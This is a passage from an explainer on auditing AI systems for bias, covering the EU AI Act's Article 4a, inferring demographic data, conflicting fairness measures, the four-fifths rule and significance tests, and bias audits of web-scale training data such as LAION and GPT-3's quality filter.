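2. Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
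3. Only authorised people who are bound to confidentiality can see the data, and the organisation controls and documents their access.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

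Some of these conditions make auditing harder. An employer that sends data on its applicants' ethnicity to an independent auditor seems to break the rule against access by other parties, though the text leaves open whether a contractor working on the employer's instructions counts as another party. The deletion rule protects applicants, but it also prevents anyone from repeating the audit on the same data later. If the employer retrains its model the following year, it may have to collect the data again.

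Article 4a also extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems (the organisations that use them) and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The same six conditions apply, and the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The change helps an employer that rents its hiring software, a case the old exception did not seem to cover. It also helps companies whose systems are not on the high-risk list, such as the Dutch dating app in one of the IAPP's examples, which wants to check whether its system disadvantages non-white users.

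Testing is voluntary for these organisations, as the article states that the extension "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. Article 10 does require providers of high-risk systems to look for bias, but only from December 2027 at the earliest. A dating company, for example, can choose not to test its system, although equality law still applies to what the system does.

### What the data protection authorities objected to

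The European Commission's draft of the change, proposed in November 2025, was looser. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, reviewed it with the EDPS. In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they supported the extension in principle but wanted narrower wording. They accepted that undetected bias can do more harm than testing for it, and that no list of high-risk systems will ever be complete.

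The legislators accepted most of the authorities' requests. The draft required only that the processing be "necessary", or "necessary and proportionate" for the newly included organisations, and the final text restored "strictly necessary" for everyone. The authorities said that the draft's use of "may" left unclear whether companies had a duty to test or only permission, so the legislators added the sentence ruling out a duty. The authorities also asked for examples of systems outside the high-risk list that would justify using sensitive data. The final text gives one example, tools that assess applications for public permits or licences.

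The authorities had less success with their request to limit the extension to cases where the risk is "sufficiently serious". The final text lists the kinds of harm that count but sets no minimum severity.

Civil society groups were more critical. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position by digital rights organisations including Amnesty International, warns that the article could make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. The groups doubt that pseudonymisation gives enough protection, since someone could identify a person from their other details combined. They also point out that most of the AI Act's requirements don't apply to systems outside the high-risk list, which makes misuse harder to detect. Data protection authorities can still investigate under the GDPR, but they need a reason to do so first.

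### Asking people, and borrowing someone else's answers

Article 4a lifts the ban on using the data but doesn't oblige anyone to provide them. If an employer asks applicants for their ethnicity, some will refuse, and the audit's result will depend on who refuses.

Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply and the employer selects 500 from group A and 300 from group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. It then sends everyone a voluntary questionnaire. In group A, 80 percent of both selected and rejected applicants answer. In group B, 80 percent of selected applicants answer, but only 40 percent of rejected applicants do. The employer now has answers from 520 group B applicants and selected 240 of them, a rate of 46 percent. Group A's rate is still 50 percent, so the measured gap is 4 points. Asking before the decision would help, because nobody would yet know the outcome, but people who expect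 discrimination may still be less willing to answer.

Auditors can avoid the questionnaire if a trusted third party already holds the information lawfully. For example, the employer might send a national statistics office a list of applicants and decisions. The office matches the list to its own records and returns only totals for each group, so the employer never learns anyone's ethnicity. Matching can introduce errors, for instance if recent immigrants are more often missing from the office's records. The office may also record something slightly different from ethnicity, such as where a person's parents were born. Totals are not enough to search for proxies across dozens of columns, so the office would have to run that analysis itself.

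Another option is to pay volunteers. Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), released in 2025, contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants consented to this use and reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry. Their consent is easier to defend than a mortgage applicant's because they weren't depending on Sony for a loan or a job. Developers can use the images to test whether software detects or recognises some groups' faces less reliably, but not to find out who is in their own training data or to test a model that ranks CVs. An employer could pay volunteers to submit CVs for that purpose, but they might differ from its real applicants.

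Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. Article 4a requires organisations to consider them first, but a generator can produce realistic combinations of ethnicity, experience and hiring outcome only if it learns from real records that contain all three. An employer without ethnicity data can't build such a generator from its own files. If it assumes how ethnicity relates to experience and hiring outcome, the audit will only measure that assumption.

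### Inferring ethnicity from a name and an address

In the US, lenders generally may not ask people who apply for credit cards or car loans about their race, yet they must not discriminate by race. Regulators and researchers have therefore often inferred it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines two pieces of census information: how common a surname is in each group, and how many members of each group live in an area. The calculation is

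P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group) × P(surname | group) × P(area | group),

where ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results for all groups still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

For example, suppose group B makes up 20 percent of the population, so the odds that a random person belongs to it are 1 to 4. If an applicant's surname is four times as common in group B as in group A, the odds for that applicant rise to 1 to 1. If members of group B are also three times as likely as members of group A to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the odds rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent.

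Multiplying the two pieces of evidence is valid only if surname and address are unrelated within each group. This may not hold if, for example, members of group B who have a typical A surname, perhaps through marriage, are also more likely to live in A neighbourhoods. The method would then overestimate the probability that they belong to group A. A more basic problem in much of Europe is that the method needs census data on ethnicity, which countries such as France and Germany don't collect.

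The US consumer finance regulator used BISG in a case against the car lender Ally that ended in a $98 million settlement, as Kallus, Mao and Zhou recount in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019). Critics replied that the method exaggerates racial gaps.

### How inferred labels distort a gap

In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) showed why the critics could be right. They imagined two neighbourhoods with 100 loan applicants each. The rich one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. An auditor knows these shares, where each applicant lives and whether they got a loan, but not which group each applicant belongs to.

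The usual approach is to assign each person to their more likely group, so everyone in the rich neighbourhood counts as A. Chen and colleagues proposed splitting each person between the groups, so someone in the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of an A applicant and 0.3 of a B applicant. The first two lenders in this table are their examples, and the third reverses the second lender's preference. The gaps are group A's approval rate minus group B's, in percentage points.

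| Lender's approvals | True gap | Gap if everyone gets their likelier group | Gap if each person is split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the rich area, no one in the poor area | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Rich area: 70% of A, 80% of B. Poor area: 20% of A, 30% of B | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Rich area: 80% of A, 70% of B. Poor area: 30% of A, 20% of B | 30 | 54 | 22 |

Assigning people to the more likely group exaggerates the gap in all three cases, because it counts successful B applicants from the rich area as A and unsuccessful A applicants from the poor area as B. Splitting each person between the groups gives the right answer for the first lender, which treats neighbours alike. But it understates the discrimination an auditor would most want to find, where a lender favours A applicants over B applicants from the same neighbourhood. This is because splitting assigns both groups the same approval rate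 within each neighbourhood.

Chen and colleagues then tried both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 whose applicants had stated their race. The public data contain no surnames, so the researchers inferred race from the census tract alone. Assigning each person to one group overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while splitting each person across groups understated them. Most people lived in tracts where white applicants were approved at a higher rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

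The result of the first method also depended on the probability required to assign someone to a group. Raising it from 50 to 90 percent increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5 to 63 percent and tended to increase the overstatement. Chen and colleagues warn that a low cut-off is not necessarily better. The error was smaller there only because two opposite errors partly cancelled out, which might not happen with other data.

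Auditors can't safely report the two estimates as a lower and an upper limit on the true gap. The true gap lay between them in the Black and Hispanic comparisons, but for the second lender in the table it is 10 points, and the estimates are 18 and 46.

### Reporting a range instead of a number

Kallus and colleagues proved that proxies of this kind cannot determine the size of a gap except under unrealistically strong conditions. They proposed calculating every gap size that fits the data.

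The second lender approved 73 people in the rich neighbourhood, which has 70 A applicants. At least 3 of the 73 must therefore be from group B, but as many as 30 could be. In the poor neighbourhood the lender approved 27 people, who could all belong to either group. If as many approvals as possible went to group A, it would have 97 out of 100 and group B would have 3, a gap of 94 points. If as many as possible went to group B, it would have 57 and group A would have 43, a gap of 14 points in B's favour. The auditor can conclude only that the gap is between −14 and 94 points.

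Real data can be almost as unhelpful. Kallus and colleagues used 14,903 US mortgage applications and inferred race from the applicant's county, income or both. All the resulting ranges contained the true gap, but they were fairly wide and none excluded zero. County predicted race better than income did, and adding income to county barely helped. Surnames might have narrowed the ranges, but this dataset didn't include them either.

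Auditors can also link the sources through a variable they share. In an example from *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), a bank has its customers' savings and occupations, and a census gives ethnicity by occupation. The researchers simulated 25,000 such audits. In each, they listed the populations that would fit both sources and calculated the gap for every one. The resulting range always contained the true gap. This is guaranteed when the two sources describe the same population. More encouragingly, it also held when the researchers made the sources disagree, as they did in 24 out of every 25 audits.

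As a single estimate, the average of each range was almost exactly right across the simulations as a whole, but much less reliable in individual audits. The error in the gap had a spread of about 15 percentage points either way. For the ratio between the two groups' approval rates, the spread was 0.41, so an audit could easily put a lender with a true ratio of 0.8 at 0.5 or 1.1. The simulations also used only three yes/no variables, and the computation needed grows exponentially as more are added.

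Missing demographic labels may do less damage when an auditor is choosing between ways to correct a model. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar compared five training methods on US census survey data, hiding between 20 and 100 percent of the race and sex labels from the methods. The recommended method changed in 37.3 percent of comparisons when labels were hidden, and in 53.8 percent when the audit was rerun with complete labels. The reruns also drew different samples of people, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Tomar used the full labels to judge the results, which a real auditor with incomplete data couldn't do.

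If an employer calculates such a range from its own records and gets −14 to 94, it knows that it can't answer its question without real ethnicity data. Article 4a requires it to record that reason before using the data. Strict necessity may then limit it to a random sample of applicants, if a sample would be large enough to measure the gap.

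## Fairness measures, small samples and averages that hide differences

An auditor who knows which group each applicant belongs to must still decide what should be equal between the groups. Researchers have proposed several fairness measures, and a model that meets one can fail another.

### Four measures of fairness

For a model that selects job applicants, Ŷ is the model's decision, 1 for selected and 0 for rejected. Y is the applicant's true suitability, 1 for someone who would do the job well and 0 for someone who wouldn't. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) is the probability that the model selects a suitable applicant from group A.

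- Demographic parity means equal selection rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B).
- Equal opportunity means that suitable applicants have the same chance of selection in both groups: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, B). This probability is the true positive rate (TPR).
- Equalised odds requires equal opportunity and also the same chance of selection for unsuitable applicants: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, B). This second probability is the false positive rate (FPR).
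- Predictive parity means that selected applicants are equally likely to be suitable: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, B). This probability is the positive predictive value (PPV).

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalised odds and equal opportunity as alternatives to demographic parity. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups, so it can rule out even a perfect model. If half of group A and 30 percent of group B are suitable, a model that selects exactly the suitable applicants fails demographic parity. It satisfies equalised odds, because in both groups it selects every suitable applicant and no unsuitable one. Equalised odds does rule out a model that is accurate only for the majority.

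Equal opportunity is easier to satisfy. According to *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018), it gives a meaningful guarantee when wrongly rejecting someone is more worrying than wrongly selecting them.

An auditor can check demographic parity without knowing Y. The other measures require knowing who was really suitable, which in practice means trusting the labels.

### Why the measures conflict

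The base rate p is the share of a group for whom Y = 1. Suppose it is 50 percent in group A and 30 percent in group B, matching the "good hire" rates in the employer's table of 10,000 applications. Suppose also that the model has a TPR and a PPV of 0.8 in both groups. These values determine the model's error rates in each group.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 500 | 300 |
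| Suitable and selected (TPR 0.8) | 400 | 240 |
| All selected (PPV 0.8) | 500 | 300 |
| Unsuitable and selected | 100 | 60 |
| All unsuitable | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 8.6% |

The same steps written as a formula are

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no false selections. In this example the difference favours group A, whose unsuitable applicants are more than twice as likely to get the job by mistake.

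Making one measure equal across the groups makes another unequal. To raise group B's false positive rate to 20 percent without changing its TPR, the employer would have to select 80 more unsuitable B applicants, which would lower B's PPV to 63 percent. Demographic parity would mean selecting 500 people from group B, at least 200 of whom would be unsuitable because the group has only 300 suitable applicants.

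Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this relationship to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, which is predictive parity.

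Both could be right because the two groups reoffended at different rates. In ProPublica's data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years, so p/(1 − p) is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If PPV and TPR were equal across the groups, this difference would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also rated a larger share of Black reoffenders than white reoffenders as high risk, which raises the ratio further. Chouldechova also found a significant imbalance with a higher cut-off for "high risk", which some critics thought ProPublica should have used.

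Many systems produce a probability instead of a yes or no. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for these scores, using three conditions. First, the scores should be calibrated in each group, so that 70 percent of the people with a score of 0.7 are suitable. Second, the average score of suitable people should be the same in both groups. Third, the average score of unsuitable people should also be the same in both groups. All three conditions can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

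A little algebra shows why. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. If the group's suitable people have an average score of s₁ and its unsuitable people have an average of s₀, then p = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀. With averages of 0.8 and 0.2, the only solution is p = 0.5, so a group with a base rate of 30 percent can't have the same averages. Two different base rates can both satisfy the equation only when s₁ is 1 and s₀ is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. The proof also applies to scores that people assign by hand.

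Someone therefore has to choose a measure, and Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately don't recommend one. The consequences of an error seem the best guide. A false positive from COMPAS may lead to a defendant losing their freedom, whereas a false positive in hiring gives someone a job. Chouldechova considers demographic parity suitable for employment or university admissions, where law or policy may call for proportional selection, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

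The base rates in these calculations also depend on how accurate the labels are. If recruiters rejected good B applicants and the data count them as unsuitable, the true base rates may be closer together than 50 and 30 percent, and some of the conflict between the fairness measures comes from the labels. A model could then satisfy equal opportunity when measured against these labels while rejecting the same good applicants the recruiters did.

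### The four-fifths rule

Selection rates are almost never exactly equal, so auditors must decide how large a gap matters. Many use the US four-fifths rule, or 80 percent rule, which Feldman and colleagues also built into their test for proxies. If an employer selects 67 percent of Black applicants and 90 percent of white applicants, the impact ratio is 67/90, or 0.74, and the procedure fails because the ratio is below 0.8.

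Four federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Many employers used tests to screen applicants, and the agencies wanted a common way to decide which tests to investigate. Employers had to show that a test was valid for the job only if it had an adverse impact, and doing so was technical and expensive.

Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, stress that the four-fifths rule was never a legal definition of discrimination. The agencies called it a "rule of thumb". Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can be evidence of adverse impact, and a larger gap may not be if there are few applicants. US courts have found against employers that met the four-fifths threshold and in favour of employers that fell below it.

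The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. In Raghavan and Kim's example, an employer that hires 2 percent of white applicants and 1.5 percent of Black applicants fails with a ratio of 0.75, although the gap is only half a percentage point. Another employer hires 90 percent and 73 percent, a gap of 17 points, and passes with a ratio of 0.81. The second employer looks much worse when rejection rates are compared, because it rejects Black applicants at 2.7 times the rate of white applicants.

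The rule is losing its official standing in the US. In a June opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The federal personnel office removed references to them from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) wants to rescind them too. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, and the National Law Review reported that the government projected in its agenda that the proposal would take effect in January 2027. Maurer (2026), in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*, reports that experts advise employers to keep checking for adverse impact.

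### Small groups and significance tests

The four-fifths rule does not account for the number of applicants. Raghavan and Kim compare a firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women with one that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. At both firms, women's hiring rate is 0.67 times men's, so both fail the rule. But if the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed for disadvantaging men instead.

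US courts therefore also look at statistical significance, meaning whether chance could easily have produced the gap. A common test divides the gap by the amount of variation to expect from chance:

z = (r_A − r_B) / √( r(1 − r)(1/n_A + 1/n_B) ),

where r_A and r_B are the two selection rates, n_A and n_B the numbers of applicants, and r the selection rate for everyone together. If both groups really had the same chance, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only one time in twenty. Results outside that range count as significant at the usual 5 percent level. For very small numbers, Fisher's exact test is more reliable because it calculates the probabilities directly.

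Suppose an employer selects 100 of 200 applicants from group A and 15 of 40 from group B. The rates are 50 and 37.5 percent, so the ratio is 0.75 and the employer fails the four-fifths rule. The rate for everyone is 115 out of 240, or 47.9 percent, which gives

z = 0.125 / √(0.479 × 0.521 × (1/200 + 1/40)) = 0.125 / 0.0865 ≈ 1.4.

Chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15 percent of the time, so the result isn't statistically significant. If every number were ten times larger, at 1,000 of 2,000 and 150 of 400, the rates and the ratio would stay the same, but z would rise to about 4.6, and chance would produce such a gap only about once in 200,000 audits.

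A finding of "no significant difference" in a group of 40 is not evidence of fairness, because the test may have had too little power, which is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. If the true chances of selection are 50 percent for group A and 37.5 percent for group B, a test with 200 applicants from A and 40 from B has a power of about 30 percent. Reaching 80 percent, a common target, takes about 740 applicants from A and 150 from B. An employer that is allowed to collect ethnicity data for only a sample of its applicants should do this calculation before deciding how many to include.

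A confidence interval describes the uncertainty better than "not significant" does. In the small example, the 95 percent interval runs from a 4-point advantage for group B to a 29-point disadvantage, so the audit has not ruled out serious discrimination.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. If an employer has 200,000 applicants from each group and selects 50 percent of one and 49.5 percent of the other, z is 3.2, although the ratio of the selection rates is 0.99. Courts usually consider both the size of a gap and its statistical significance, and Raghavan and Kim think courts should do the same for algorithms.

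### Intersecting groups and repeated tests

Some people are disadvantaged by a combination of characteristics. Suppose an employer selects a quarter of the women over 50 from group B and half of all other applicants. If 40 of the 1,000 women who apply are over 50 and from group B, the selection rate is 49 percent for women and 50 percent for men. If group B has 600 applicants, its rate is 48 percent. An auditor who checked sex and group separately would not be worried by differences this small.

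Testing every combination of characteristics can reveal differences that averages hide, but the groups soon become small. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, three age bands and two categories of disability make 60 combinations. With 2,400 applicants, each combination has only 40 people on average.

Testing so many groups also produces false alarms. An auditor who compares each of the 60 groups with everyone else at the 5 percent significance level can expect about three significant results even if the employer treats everybody alike. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 95 percent.

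The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 60 comparisons then has to reach a z of about 3.3 instead of 1.96. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 percent, but makes real discrimination even harder to find. If each member of a group of 40 has a 37.5 percent chance of selection and everyone else has a 50 percent chance, the correction cuts the chance of detecting that gap from about 34 percent to 3 percent. A less strict alternative limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups the auditor flags. An auditor can also choose a few combinations in advance, based on complaints or earlier cases, and treat anything else they find as a reason to collect more data.

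Reporting only the largest gap, without the tests, can still mislead, because chance alone can produce a large gap when there are many small groups. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) measures unfairness by the largest difference in average outcome between any two groups. If every person in 60 groups of 40 had a 50 percent chance of selection, the highest group selection rate would typically be near 68 percent and the lowest near 32 percent. The impact ratio would then be below 0.5 without any discrimination.

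An auditor who can submit cases to the model doesn't have to wait for more applicants. Ajarra and Basu developed a method to measure the gaps without reconstructing the whole model, by choosing informative cases from a pool. It records which group has the advantage in each comparison. One version also allows for a model owner who falsifies some answers to hide a gap, provided the chance of a false answer stays below one half. The cases still have to resemble real applicants, because the size of the gap depends on who applies. The method tests only the model, so it would not detect a recruiter who ignores the model's advice for some groups.

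### Totals that hide differences

Group totals can also hide discrimination when the groups are large. Suppose an employer fills two jobs, and 100 people from each group apply for each job.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60% | 30% | 0.5 |
| Job 2 | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |
| Both jobs | 45% | 45% | 1 |

The total is equal, but the gap within each job is far too large to be due to chance (z is 4.3 in both jobs, in opposite directions). An applicant from group B who wanted the first job gains nothing from the employer's preference for group B in the second.

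Overall selection rates can also suggest discrimination when both groups have the same selection rate within each job. Suppose job 1 selects 60 percent of applicants from each group and job 2 selects 30 percent. If 150 people from group A apply for job 1 and 50 for job 2, while 50 from group B apply for job 1 and 150 for job 2, the overall rates are 52.5 percent for A and 37.5 percent for B, a B-to-A ratio of 0.71. Comparing the groups within each job removes the gap. But if the employer steered B applicants towards job 2, that comparison would also hide the effect of the steering. An auditor should report both the overall and the within-job rates and find out why the groups applied for different jobs.

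Differences in selection rates between groups can also change with location and date. Raghavan and Kim point out that a model with equal selection rates in New York may have unequal ones in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. A vendor therefore can't truthfully say that its model passes the four-fifths rule in general, only that it passed on a particular dataset.

A single cut-off can hide differences in a ranking. Suppose a screening tool passes 50 of 100 applicants from each of two groups, giving an impact ratio of 1, but 18 of the 20 highest scores belong to group A. If the recruiter interviews only the top 20, the interview rates are 18 percent for group A and 2 percent for group B. To detect this difference, the auditor has to compare selection rates at the point in the ranking where the recruiter stops, or compare the whole distribution of scores.

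Sometimes it isn't clear whom to count. Some tools search a platform's profiles and recommend the ten best matches to a recruiter, although nobody has applied. The pool could be everyone on the platform, people in the same industry or only those with the right qualifications. The impact ratio may differ for each pool, and a firm that audits itself can choose the pool that gives the most favourable ratio.

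### What to measure besides selection rates

Raghavan and Kim object mainly to using the four-fifths rule as a design target. Developers often test a new model's selection rates, remove variables that contribute to a gap and rebuild the model until it passes. This may reduce unfairness, or it may only reduce the risk of a lawsuit. A model that picks people at random would also pass. A developer can improve the ratio without changing the model by adding well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group to the test data. Using a smaller test dataset also makes a statistically significant gap less likely.

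One proposal would keep comparisons of selection rates but add three checks before a firm puts a model into use. The first is predictive validity, or how well the model predicts the outcome overall. For a yes/no decision, the firm would report precision and recall (also called PPV and TPR) at the cut-off it intends to use. The second is differential validity, which is how well the model predicts the outcome within each group. A tool might select 30 percent of applicants from each of groups A and B, but choose well among A applicants and almost at random among B applicants. Comparing selection rates would not reveal this, and the employer might later conclude that B employees perform worse. The third is subgroup calibration, which checks whether people with the same score have the same outcomes in each group. The impossibility results do not prevent firms from meeting these requirements, because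 firms would have to report the figures, not make them all equal.

The timing matters because all three checks require Y. Raghavan and Kim argue that developers have Y in their training data, whereas nobody has it for the applicants a model rejects once it is in use. This advantage is smaller in hiring, because training data on job performance usually lack Y for applicants whom recruiters rejected.

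Biased labels would distort the new checks too, but they don't affect selection rates, so there is good reason to keep both. Raghavan and Kim also suggest fitting a separate model to each group. If the best models for two groups are very different, similar people may have received different labels. Researchers have mostly used this test with simple linear models and are still adapting it to more complex ones.

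Small groups also limit these checks. If forty group B applicants are spread evenly over ten score bands, each band has only four of them, too few to tell whether a score means the same thing for them as for group A. Even with enough data, the people who later apply may differ from those in the test. Raghavan and Kim therefore oppose giving legal immunity to firms that pass an audit, which would reward firms for choosing the dataset most likely to produce a pass.

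## Auditing the web-scale data behind general-purpose models

An employer can also ask a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, to rank its applicants. Developers first pretrain such a model on billions of web pages or images, for instance by having it predict the next word of a text. The checks on the employer's table of 10,000 applications are hard to apply to this data, which has no row for each person, no column for their group, and no single label, such as "good hire", that an auditor could check for errors. It is also unclear whether the data should represent the world's population, everyone who writes online, or the people who will use the model.

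Outsiders often can't see the data at all. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) complain that Google's papers on its image generators Imagen and Parti conceal critical details about the training data. They instead audited LAION, a family of open datasets that developers have used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION pairs web images with their alt-text, the short description a web page attaches to a picture. Open data are hard to audit too. The version with 2 billion English captions takes up 6.2 terabytes, and LAION supplies only links to the pictures, which become unavailable as websites remove them.

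### Sampling and counting with a classifier

Web-scale datasets contain too many captions for people to read, so auditors use software to classify a sample. Birhane and colleagues tested whether a larger dataset contains a larger share of hateful text. They took 100,000 captions from each of the 160 files that make up two LAION datasets, which gave them 3.2 million captions from the version with 400 million images and 12.8 million from the version with 2 billion. They used an open-source classifier, pysentimiento, to estimate the probability that each caption was hateful, targeted at particular people, or aggressive, and counted a caption if any of the three probabilities exceeded 0.5.

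The rate was 0.298 percent in the smaller dataset and 0.344 percent in the larger one, a difference of 46 captions per 100,000. That is an increase of 15 percent. The reported increase of "nearly 12%" is more cautious because it compares the top of the smaller dataset's confidence interval with the bottom of the larger one's.

With samples this large, chance can't explain the difference, but the classifier's mistakes might. Suppose a share p of captions is really hateful, and the classifier catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest. Then

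measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p).

A classifier that wrongly flags 3 in 1,000 harmless captions would give a hate rate of 0.3 percent for a dataset with no hate. If it catches the same share of hateful captions and wrongly flags the same share of harmless ones in both datasets, the dataset with more hate will still have the higher measured rate. But if harmless captions in the larger dataset are slightly harder to classify, an increase of 0.05 percentage points in the share wrongly flagged would be enough to produce the whole gap. One caption that scored 0.90 for hate was a political headline about Biden's spending going to illegal immigrants, which people might classify differently. Birhane and colleagues knew of no research on how well pysentimiento works on different varieties of English, and they encourage others to repeat the audit with other classifiers.

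An auditor can estimate s and f by having people check a random sample of captions from each dataset. Missed hateful captions take much more checking to find than false alarms.

The increase may be due to looser filtering rather than the dataset's size. LAION kept an image-text pair only if it met a minimum score from CLIP, an OpenAI model that rates how well an image matches a text. LAION lowered that minimum from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger dataset, which Birhane and colleagues mention as a possible explanation.

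### Counting who appears with which words

Co-occurrence counts show how often a group appears together with another term, such as an occupation or an insult. In text, an auditor can search for words that name the group. Image captions often leave out a person's sex or ethnicity, so Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in the pictures. Detection software found 277 million people, about 200 million of whom appeared large enough to classify. Three AI models labelled a sample. The researchers then trained classifiers for perceived gender and ethnicity, mainly on the pictures where all three models agreed, and used these classifiers to label everyone else.

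Of the people, 42 percent were classified as men and 35 percent as women. About 28 percent were classified as white, four times as many as were classified as Black, the next largest group. The classifier could not assign an ethnicity to more than half of the people.

The researchers then collected all images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared the people in them with the dataset as a whole. The share of men was 57 percent higher than expected, that of Black people 51 percent higher, and that of Middle Eastern people 206 percent higher, or about three times the expected share. The share of white people was 22 percent lower. These figures show an association between pictures and words but not the role of the person pictured, since a caption about a crime may accompany a picture of a suspect, a victim or a police officer.

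The classifiers also affect these results. The gender classifier was right on 97 percent of test pictures, but three other models had already agreed on most of those pictures, so they were probably easier than average. Ethnicity labels are harder to check because there is hardly a right answer to compare them with. Two people who labelled 648 pictures agreed with each other (kappa 0.65) barely more than they agreed with the classifier (0.64). The gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when most of the person was hidden. If the ethnicity classifier similarly labelled people as Middle Eastern because they wore desert uniforms, it would exaggerate the link between that group and violence.

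### Testing which texts a filter removes

Before training, developers filter the text they collect to remove spam, pornography, insults and bad writing, and these filters can remove some groups' writing more often than others'. An auditor can test this without access to the final dataset by running a filter on texts whose origin is known.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined the quality filter OpenAI used to select training data for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. OpenAI had trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random web pages, and treated text as higher quality the more it resembled the first group. The researchers rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. They chose school newspapers because they could link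 each school to census data on its area.

Schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas got higher scores, though each effect was modest. On a scale from 0 to 100, a score was one point higher where the share of adults with a degree was 17 percentage points higher, or where homes cost twice as much. Combined, the researchers' estimates imply a gap of about 11 points between two otherwise similar schools, one in an entirely urban county where 60 percent of local adults have degrees, and the other in an entirely rural county where 20 percent do and homes cost a quarter as much. But all the measured characteristics together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

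Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between the filter's scores for factually reliable and unreliable news outlets, which makes this drawback harder to justify. Subject matter had a large effect on the scores. Students' opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. The researchers didn't train a model on the filtered text, so their study doesn't show how much these scoring differences change what a model writes.

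More recently, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters on sentences from about 100,000 English web documents. One filter, a list of sexual words, flagged 61 percent of the sentences that mentioned women and 47 percent of those that mentioned men. It flagged 77 percent of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people. Another filter, a list of slurs, flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people.

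These percentages are so high because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. They therefore can't show which group loses more text overall. Suppose the web has 10,000 sentences about women and 10,000 about men, and the filters flag 100 of those about women and 200 of those about men. If the word list flags 61 of the 100 and 94 of the 200, the percentages are 61 for women and 47 for men, even though the list has removed more sentences about men.

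Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5 percent of those that the filters flagged. The researchers chose many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, so the figure probably overstates how often filters are wrong. The result still gives developers a reason to check what their filters delete.

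### Whether image generators amplify the bias in their data

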